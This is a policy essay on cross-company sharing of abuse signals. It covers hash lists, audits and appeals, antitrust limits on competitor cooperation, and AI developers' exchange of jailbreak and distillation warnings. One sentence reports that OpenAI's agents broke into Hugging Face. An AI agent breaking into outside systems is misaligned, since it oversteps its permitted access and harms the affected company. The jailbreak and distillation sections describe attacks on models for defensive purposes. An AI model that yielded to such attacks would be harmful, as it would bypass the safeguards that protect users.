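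Douek therefore wants limits on cooperation instead of a ban. She supports sharing where material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and where small companies can't build the tools themselves. She opposes it where the material is lawful, people reasonably disagree about it, and the companies would be sharing a policy rather than a tool. She would decide cases in between on evidence, such as how accurate the technology is and how much political speech it might catch. This test is sensible, but GIFCT's database doesn't fit it neatly because it lists attack footage and contested propaganda together. Members could apply the test themselves by using only some of GIFCT's labels, if the labels are accurate.

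### Comparing the remedies

Independent audits are the best way to find wrong entries. Suppose auditors examined a random sample of 1,000 of GIFCT's 408,000 distinct items and judged 20 to be wrong. The error rate would be about 2%, give or take roughly one percentage point, so between 4,000 and 12,000 items would be wrong. The sample would cost little compared with running the database, and NCMEC's American list has already had an outside audit. Auditors can't judge a hash without the file, so GIFCT would first need a way to provide files. Members could send an auditor a random sample when they submit the hashes, before they delete the originals.

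Auditors also need enough power to find what companies would prefer to hide. The Global Network Initiative has checked its members' human rights commitments since its founding in 2008. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance showed that those checks had missed how much user data many members shared with the US government, and the EFF resigned from the group. A more critical human rights audit of the Internet Watch Foundation that year found its appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust".

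Researchers could look for problems auditors aren't instructed to check for, such as whether wrong entries are concentrated in Arabic or in posts by journalists. But they could learn almost nothing from hashes alone, the law restricts who may hold child abuse images, and Lantern's account signals link named people to alleged crimes. Access is therefore most practical for terrorist material, where an archive like Tech Against Terrorism's could provide the files. For Lantern, a few vetted researchers could work on the Tech Coalition's own systems with names removed.

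To recover her accounts, the woman in the support group would need notice and a way to appeal, since neither audits nor research would help her do that. A company could tell her that another company's signal had contributed to its decision, without naming that other company. Companies can fairly object to giving immediate notice in every case, because it could prompt a real offender to destroy evidence during a police investigation. They could delay notice in such cases, but a permanent exception for child safety would deny it to the people facing the most damaging accusations.

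Douek proposes that a successful challenge on one platform should feed back to the whole network. In Lantern, the first company to reverse a decision could flag the signal, and every company that had acted on it would have to review its own decision. Users would need one appeal instead of five, which would most help people on services with poor appeals processes. The system would have to distinguish reversals that clear only a particular post from those that invalidate the hash. If a newspaper wins an appeal over a still from an execution video, its post was legitimate but the hash may still be correct. If the picture turns out to come from a feature film, the hash itself is wrong and every member should drop it. Companies should also remain free to reach different answers, because binding rulings from a central appeals body would bring back the uniformity Douek worries about.

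Published error rates would show whether the other remedies were working. GIFCT's first transparency report mainly counted hashes, and douek pointed out that this rewards members for adding entries rather than getting them right. BSR's proposed counts of unfounded signals and wrongful removals would be better, but counting only successful appeals would miss the many people who never appeal. An audit of a random sample of closed accounts could also find errors that were never appealed. Companies acted on 31,504 accounts through Lantern in 2025. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, about 315 accounts belonged to people wrongly accused of sexually exploiting children.

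## When does cooperation between rivals break antitrust law?

Even an error-free shared list could be illegal, because antitrust law addresses whether competitors have agreed to stop competing, and only indirectly whether they treated a user fairly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American rule on agreements, forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Because almost every contract restrains somebody, courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff under section 1 must therefore show that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably harmed competition.

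### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down. Courts have treated informal understandings, even a "wink and a nod", as agreements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), a brief in a lawsuit over online news. But similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons not to expand.

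The same reasoning probably covers the platforms that dropped Alex Jones soon after Apple did. If each was only imitating Apple, they made no agreement. But if their executives had first promised one another to act, the same removals on the same dates could have supported a lawsuit.

Formal programs such as Lantern and GIFCT can't rely on this defense, because their members exchange information deliberately and under written rules. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, the latest prices they charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held that the exchange itself was joint action. A consortium can still dispute what its members agreed to do. GIFCT's members agreed to keep a common list of hashes, but they did not agree to delete every file that matches it.

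### Conduct that courts condemn outright

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers fall into this category. So do some group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, especially when powerful firms use the boycott to cut off a rival from something it needs. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as price-fixing, even though the lawyers' existing fees were low.

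Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their actual effects. The plaintiff can either show harm directly, through higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or show that the companies have market power and that the agreement is likely to harm competition. The companies then have to show that the agreement benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win, for example by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

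Courts sometimes shorten this analysis when the harm is obvious. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court concluded without an elaborate study of the market that the dentists had stopped competing over a service their customers wanted.

### Why safety is a weak defense

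The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and that badly designed structures would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true, because Congress had already decided that competition generally produces lower prices and better goods and services. A defendant may argue that its rule helps competition work, but not that competition is harmful in its line of business. Only Congress can make an exception for trades where competition is too dangerous.

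This leaves room for some safety arguments. Platforms that pool hashes can each offer a service with less abuse on it, which is an ordinary competitive benefit. Suppose instead that five platforms agree not to offer live video to new accounts, because any platform that offered it would attract users from the others. The rule might well prevent some broadcasts of violence, but their defense would be that competition for users leads to unsafe products, which is the engineers' argument. Each platform could lawfully adopt the same rule on its own.

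### Hashes, bans and content policies

Suppose three platforms that together have most of the users in their market want to cooperate against abuse. The table shows whether each of three kinds of cooperation would likely break antitrust law. No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the answers are inferences from cases in other industries.

| What the platforms do | Likely answer | Facts that would change it |
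|---|---|---|
| Swap hashes of banned files | Lawful under the rule of reason | Members must delete every match, shut out a small rival, or also exchange prices and business plans |
| Agree to ban the same user | Probably lawful for a proven offender, uncertain for others | The user competes with a member, or the ban is meant to force worse terms on the user |
| Agree on a common content policy | Probably lawful if optional, doubtful if binding | The policy only restates the law, or members punish anyone who departs from it |

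Sharing hashes is the safest of the three because members exchange facts but still make their own decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice distinguishes sharing information other than prices from agreeing how to act on it. Courts typically examine such sharing under the rule of reason, while agreements on how to act can get much harsher treatment.

Restricting access to the list can also raise antitrust problems. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court found that the news agency had violated the Sherman Act by forbidding its member newspapers to sell news to outsiders and letting members block their own competitors from joining. Lantern shows applications to existing participants. This is harmless if they only point out that an applicant handles data carelessly, but it would start to resemble the Associated Press case if a large platform could veto a smaller rival.

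An agreement to ban the same user is a joint refusal to deal, so it resembles a boycott. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because platforms usually gain no advantage over rivals by excluding one person, and losing one user rarely affects competition in a whole market. If the person is extorting children, the platforms can also easily justify the ban. But if a popular video maker demanded a larger share of advertising revenue, and all three platforms agreed to ban her until she gave up, they would be boycotting a supplier over price, as the Washington lawyers boycotted the city. A court might condemn that agreement outright.

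The outcome of the lawsuit in which the Justice Department filed its brief depends on whether the excluded users were competitors. The plaintiffs are online news publishers and others, including Jim Hoft, who was also a plaintiff in *Murthy*. They say that the Washington Post, the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press used a partnership called the Trusted News Initiative to get platforms to exclude rival publishers who contradicted their reporting on COVID-19 and politics. The news organizations reply that they only shared information about disinformation, and that each platform then applied its own policies. In that account, the partnership works like a hash list. The department took no position on which account is true.

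A common content policy carries the most risk, because users choose between platforms partly on what each one allows. If the policy is a voluntary standard that any member can ignore, a court would weigh its benefits and harms. If members must follow it, the agreement fixes a feature of their products, much as the Indiana dentists' agreement did. A rule against material that is already illegal would be easier to defend, since platforms can't lawfully compete by offering it.

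A voluntary standard can still lead to antitrust liability. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety device made by Hydrolevel. An official of a competing firm helped lead the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code, and he helped produce a letter suggesting that the device was unsafe. The firm's salesmen then used the letter to discourage buyers. Although the code was formally advisory, customers took it very seriously, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. A platform with influence over a shared definition of "spam" or "scam" could harm a smaller rival in a similar way.

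### X's suit against its advertisers

The most prominent attempt to treat decisions about content as collusion concerns advertisers, not platforms. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large brands, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which set common standards for content that advertisers might not want near their ads. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several companies, alleging that they used GARM to organize a boycott of the platform after Elon Musk bought it. Webster (2024), in *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*, reported that GARM halted its work two days after X sued because it could not afford to fight the suit.

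Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed X's suit on March 26, 2026. A private plaintiff has to show *antitrust injury*, a loss caused by reduced competition and not merely by someone else's business decision. Boyle found none. According to TechSpot, she gave the absence of any measurable benefit to rival platforms as an example of what was missing. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so X could not file the same claims again.

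Two briefs to the appeals court criticize this reasoning. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, objects to the idea that a boycott injures a company in the antitrust sense only if its competitors take part. When buyers or sellers band together to get better terms, the harm falls on the party they bargain with. For example, the city that faced the lawyers' boycott was their customer.

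The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* takes neither side and makes the narrower argument that a judge should first assume the boycott was illegal and then ask whether it caused X's losses, which it would have. Whether the boycott harmed competition is a separate question. These objections seem right about antitrust injury, but X could win on that point and still lose, because Boyle also found that X had not described any harm to competition.

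X settled with the federation in July 2026, and they said in a joint statement that the deal "resets the relationship" (TechSpot, *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, 2026). X's claims against the advertisers continue on appeal. In August the Justice Department sided with X against ten of the advertisers (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have since asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

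Rumble, a video platform, brought a similar suit against the federation and others. The same federal court dismissed it without prejudice, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*, so Rumble can sue again. Neither plaintiff has won a ruling on the merits, but GARM closed anyway. A lawsuit may likewise force a small consortium to close, even if the consortium would eventually have won.

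### The FTC's inquiry and its orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can sue without showing that it suffered any injury. In February 2025 it opened a public inquiry into "technology platform censorship" and invited comments from users whom platforms had banned, cut off from earning money or quietly made less visible. The request for comments was not a formal investigation and did not require anyone to answer. DiResta, in *A Comment on the Comment Call*, objected that the request's bias was obvious from its opening sentence. Comments closed that May, and the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

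The Federal Trade Commission went further against the advertising industry, sending subpoenas to 17 companies in late May 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News, to find out whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. It also demanded records from Media Matters, a watchdog group that had reported on ads appearing beside offensive posts on X. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a court blocked that demand in August 2025, and an appeals court kept the block in place in October.

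The FTC got its first results through a merger. In September 2025, it approved the large advertising agency Omnicom's purchase of its competitor Interpublic (IPG), on the condition that Omnicom would not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. A client can still give Omnicom its own list of sites to avoid. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* complained that the order ignored the merger's much likelier effects on competition.

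In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The plaintiffs alleged that since 2018 the agencies had worked through GARM and another trade body to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that websites below it, including those with "misinformation", risked losing all advertising. All three agencies settled, and a judge approved the orders. The FTC then reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies.

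These settlements show what the agencies were willing to accept, not what a court would decide after hearing both sides. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* notes that the three agencies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson cast the only vote for the cases, and the other commissioner recused himself.

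Still, the FTC's theory fits section 1 better than X's did. X complained that its customers had left, while the FTC alleged that agencies had agreed on one brand-safety standard instead of competing to offer different tools, which left advertisers with less choice. An enforcer could make nearly the same complaint on behalf of users if platforms adopted a binding common content policy.

### Antitrust and the First Amendment

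In *Content Moderation and Antitrust*, Gilman and Sperry (2025), of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group generally skeptical of antitrust intervention, think such cases would usually fail. They accept that companies compete on quality as well as price. Their first objection is that nobody can say which moderation policy is better. They contrast this with a 1965 case in which pasta makers had agreed to limit how much semolina, the best and most expensive wheat, they put in macaroni. Nobody disputed that more semolina made better macaroni, and the agreement held down the price of wheat. With moderation, some users see censorship where others see an improvement.

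They also argue that the Constitution limits antitrust enforcement here. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting content moderation, the Supreme Court said that a government may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. An antitrust order that made a platform carry certain posts would probably be that kind of interference.

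Advertisers have a related defense. The Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who sought equal treatment and no special advantage for themselves. It did not protect the boycott by the Washington lawyers, who wanted higher fees. Advertisers who avoid offensive content fall somewhere between these cases, since they may object to the content, fear for their reputations or both.

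The U.S. Department of Justice had answered some of this in its brief a few months earlier. It argued that readers of news value a range of viewpoints, so companies that agree to exclude some viewpoints reduce quality for readers. It also relied on the 1945 Associated Press case, in which the Supreme Court refused to give publishers a "peculiar constitutional sanctuary" from the Sherman Act. Gilman and Sperry reply that the case concerned the exclusion of competitors, not moderation, and that the Court's order did not make the Associated Press publish anything.

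That last point helps the enforcers as much as it helps their critics. The order stopped the newspapers from combining to keep news from others, but left each one free to reject any story. An order that only forbids rival platforms to agree on a policy would similarly leave each free to moderate as it likes. It would also avoid much of the macaroni problem, because the enforcer would be defending users' choice between policies without having to say which is best. The enforcer would still have to prove that users had lost that choice because of the agreement.

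The First Amendment objection is much stronger when an order restricts what one company may decide by itself. Gilman and Sperry read the Omnicom order this way because it also limits Omnicom's freedom to decline advertising on its own initiative. They compare it with *Vullo*, the case about the insurance regulator and the NRA, and suggest that an antitrust enforcer may be using its power over a merger to obtain what it could not order directly. An enforcer that threatens antitrust action over lawful moderation can itself exert unlawful pressure.

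### How cyber defenders got legal comfort

Companies once had similar worries about warning each other of hackers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that lawyers had advised some of them not to share threat information with competitors. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, are very different from prices or production plans.

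The statement did not change the law and could not stop private plaintiffs or state officials from suing, so Congress added an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, or help each other prevent and respond to attacks, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts or share plans for future competition.

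Under this exemption, two platforms can share the address of a phishing site or the hash of a computer virus with little antitrust risk. The exemption probably doesn't cover the hash of a terrorist film or a list of fake political accounts, because neither the film nor the accounts threaten the security of a computer system. When platforms share those, the ordinary rule of reason applies.

The exemption has also become less dependable. Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection, but with renewals this short, a company can't safely rely on the exemption for a permanent information exchange without checking that it still applies.

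Companies also lost some general guidance in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies analyzed joint projects and included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The largest platforms would often have been too big to qualify, so small companies lost the most. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement.

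A group can still ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. That wait may be acceptable for a new hash database, whose rules change slowly, but it is too long for companies that discover a threat today and want to agree on a response by tomorrow. This is partly why some members of Congress have proposed an exemption for AI developers.

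## How do AI developers share warnings with each other?

AI developers already exchange some warnings without an exemption. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most capable AI models. The Forum has described the rules of this exchange in fair detail, but it has published almost no evidence of how well the exchange works.

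### What the Forum's members share

The members had begun sharing warnings before they signed the agreement. Anthropic had published several *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about both.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's defenses, such as jailbreaks or deliberately corrupted training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and members may share information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons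 or carrying out cyberattacks.

Jailbreaks are probably the easiest of these warnings to share, because a recipient can quickly test one on its own model and the warning need not name any user. Threat information is more like the account signals in Lantern, because it may accuse a particular person or company. Capability warnings are commercially sensitive, since telling rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals something about the developer's next product.

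The Forum's definition of a threat covers attacks on models, so it probably leaves out using an ordinary chatbot account to write scam messages. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow on purpose, to concentrate on serious risks that existing channels handle badly. Lantern is a channel for some other misuse. Its members share AI prompts, but only those related to child sexual exploitation.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. A company may train its own model to resist jailbreaks shared by a rival, but may not use them to make a more attractive product. The Forum has not explained in its announcements who checks that members follow this rule.

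The Frontier Model Forum published its only detailed account of the results, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, in February 2026. According to this account, members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for *dual-use* prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

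The update does not give the number of warnings, the share that proved wrong, or the number of accounts closed or models changed as a result. Lantern's published totals can't show how much abuse companies would have missed without sharing, but outsiders could at least see from them that account signals collapsed in 2025. Nobody outside the Forum could notice a similar collapse in the Forum's warnings. The members have a good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of jailbreaks.

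A common severity scale that the Forum proposed in November 2026 could make such counts more useful. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the scale, which is modeled on the one security teams use to rank software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use. A company that received 50 jailbreaks in a week could use the grades to decide which to fix first. The Forum could also publish the number at each grade without revealing the jailbreaks themselves.

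### Who is outside

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup or smaller developer, as Just Security points out. Chinese developers are not members either. SpaceXAI's absence matters because US agencies list its Grok models among those that Chinese companies have copied, alongside models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to pilot information sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still "working to expand" the exchange. As of June, its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed no announcement that the pilot had begun, so it had either not started or started without one.

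Small companies would probably gain the most from joining, as the weakest platform did in the three-platform model. They have fewer people to search for jailbreaks and fewer lawyers to decide what they may discuss with a competitor. But each new member is another company that could leak a dangerous jailbreak, which may be one reason the expansion is slow.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, terms that people often use interchangeably. Suppose a developer discovers that a jailbreak makes its model help people break into the control systems of water plants. Telling other developers before anyone is hurt is information sharing. If someone then uses the jailbreak to shut down a plant, the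 law may require the developer to notify a government body, which is incident reporting. Closing the attacker's account, repairing the safeguard and helping the plant recover are incident response.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | A developer and a regulator | The affected developer and whoever can help contain the harm |
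| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and recovery |
| Nearest equivalent for platforms | Lantern | The CyberTipline | GIFCT's Incident Response Framework |

The Forum wants to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators, mainly because it expects companies to share less if telling a rival about a near miss automatically creates a duty to report it. It also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, so that minor reports don't bury the serious ones. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the many incomplete reports that companies send to the CyberTipline give it some support.

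The Frontier Model Forum only runs the information sharing. It stated in slides for a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its brief describes incident response as the job of the affected developer, with help from lawyers, technical consultants and sometimes government agencies. The Forum has not announced an emergency procedure like GIFCT's, though OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

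### What the government runs

The US government has several channels to AI developers, but none appears to be a standing exchange through which developers warn one another about misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under separate agreements with each company. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (later renamed SpaceXAI) joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The government can use this testing to learn what a model can do, but the agreements don't provide a way for Google to learn that OpenAI has caught a criminal.

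On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary system for early government access, a committee chairman explained in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). The resulting framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and right wanted the framework released and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

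The government also issues public warnings. A joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA, and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and urges American ones to compare activity across developers, cloud services and resellers, but leaves the American companies to set up that comparison themselves. Developers' sharing of information about hostile users is also best documented in the case of distillation.

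### Distillation as a test case

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some let customers do it too. American companies object when a competitor violates their terms of service by secretly sending their models huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. They also say that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards.

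In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the requests looked ordinary individually, but Anthropic recognized the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same few model skills.

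This resembles coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media, except that the accounts are trying to extract something rather than persuade anyone. Each company also sees only part of it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that a customer can reach the same model through its developer or through a cloud service. Someone who uses Claude through Amazon sends requests to Amazon, not Anthropic, and Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs with the models' developers. Resellers that combine many customers' requests make the source even harder to identify.

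CNAS has suggested four kinds of information that developers could usefully exchange. The weaknesses in the table come partly from platforms' earlier experience.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as email addresses and payment details | Accounts at two companies have the same owner or payer | It identifies people, and one reseller's account may serve many customers |
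| Network origins, such as internet addresses | Requests to two companies come from the same place | Addresses change hands, and honest customers may share them |
| Behavior patterns, such as volume and repeated wording | Seemingly separate accounts act as a group | Researchers and businesses also send large batches of similar requests |
| Hashed prompts | Two companies received the same text | An ordinary hash matches only identical text |

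A hashed prompt lets the recipient check whether it has received the same text without seeing what another company's customer wrote. Behavior patterns may be more useful against a group that varies its wording, and a company can describe them without naming anyone, but they are the easiest to misread. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that every common technique for extracting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses. A university that asks a model to explain its answers to 50,000 exam questions could look much like a distiller until someone checks who sent the requests.

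The companies have started to share such signals. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud services and authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. The Star's longer version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reported that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

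### How strong is the evidence of copying?

American companies and agencies agree that large-scale distillation is happening, and the number of fraudulent accounts is hard to explain otherwise. Their claims about how much particular companies gained from it are less convincing. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion *tokens*, the small units of text that models process. It concludes that even a third of the total would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens thought to make up one of the main training datasets for DeepSeek's R1 model.

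But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the three companies' exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, that is about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which is smaller than the R1 dataset. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American models or in undetected campaigns, but Anthropic's figures alone don't show that.

The government's warning also mistakenly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The mistake doesn't undermine the whole warning, but it suggests that companies should check the details of a shared accusation before acting on it, as Lantern's rules require.

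Developers also have a commercial interest in sharing these warnings. According to The Star, the companies fear that imitators will undercut their prices and take their customers, and US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Neither Meta nor Discord gains an advantage over a competitor when Meta warns Discord about a child abuser, but three leading developers that exchange evidence about a cheaper rival may be protecting their prices as well as the public.

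### Identifying distillation and countering it

This overlap helps explain why the Forum's members have been cautious. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that they had "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security reported that they had not discussed how to counter it.

In antitrust terms, developers who help each other identify distillation are exchanging facts, but if they counter it together, they could be agreeing on what to do. If OpenAI tells Google that a set of payment cards belongs to a distillation campaign, Google can check its own accounts and decide for itself what to do. If the two agree to close all the accounts on the same day, refuse to sell to a certain reseller or offer their newest models only to selected customers, they are jointly deciding whom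 to serve, and the customers they exclude may also be competitors.

OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information to stop distillation, so Just Security goes too far in writing that American companies are not working together on this. In Meserole's more precise account, the members have some shared means of detection but, at least as of June, no shared response. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and for guidance on distillation in particular. A Senate bill would go further and exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law.

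In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful. Each company can do this alone. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. If several developers acted on the same mistaken signal, the customer would get worse answers from all of them, and could hardly appeal because nobody would have announced the decision.

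### Warnings that developers publish

Developers also publish reports on misuse, which companies outside the Forum can read. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) include surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic hopes other developers will recognize similar patterns on their own services.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning that a model works through before it answers. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored user conversations. It traced the earliest activity to the first week of July, almost three months before the public learned of it. Other developers may have received a private warning sooner.

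A published report reaches startups as easily as it reaches Google, and independent researchers can question it. But the people it describes can read it too, so a developer has good reason to leave out the account details that would help another company most. Publishing also doesn't fix weak detection. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that leading companies had "mixed success" in finding and preventing misuse, partly because they also want their products to be easy to use.

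No AI developer appears to have publicly described closing accounts because another developer warned it. The nearest example is Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaigns, which said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behavior on their platforms, and that this helped Anthropic decide who was responsible. Anthropic did not name the partners or say whether they acted. This is evidence that companies can usefully compare what they see, but it is much weaker than the Brazilian case from Lantern, in which MEGA acted on Meta's link.

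### When one person uses several providers

Distillation is detectable because it requires a very large number of requests. But a single person who wants to do harm may need only a few, and can send each one to a different company.

Suppose a fraudster is setting up a fake charity. One AI service designs a logo, another writes an appeal for donations and a third translates it. Each request is ordinary on its own, and only the fraudster can see how they combine to cause harm, so none of the services has a reason to refuse.

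In principle, the companies could find such people by comparing records. Suppose a million people use all three services, and ten of them are fraudsters of this kind. Suppose also that in a given month 1% of honest users ask for a logo, 1% for a donation appeal and 1% for such a translation, and that these choices are unrelated. Each company then receives its request from about 10,000 honest people and ten fraudsters, so a person picked at random from that group has about a one in a thousand chance of being a fraudster. But only about one honest person would make all three requests, so ten of the roughly 11 people who did would be fraudsters.

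In practice, however, these requests are not independent, because people who start genuine charities also need logos, appeals and translations. If one honest user in 2,000 were starting a charity, about 500 more people would make all three requests, and only about 2% of the people on the combined list would be fraudsters. To produce this list, each company would have had to give the others details of about 10,000 customers, nearly all of them innocent.

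Sharing is more promising when one company has already seen something plainly wrong. If the fraudster asks the translation service how to stop donors from discovering that the charity doesn't exist, that company could pass on the details of the account, and the other two would have one customer to check. The companies would need to share an email address, payment method or other detail that identifies the customer on each service, because the fraudster sent each company different text and hashed prompts would not match. Identifying the customer makes this kind of warning both more useful and more intrusive than a shared jailbreak.

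Even a perfect exchange of warnings would miss some of these cases, because anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests.

### The September 2026 talks

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed broader cooperation with its two main rivals. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, told reporters on September 15 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the other two companies did not immediately comment.

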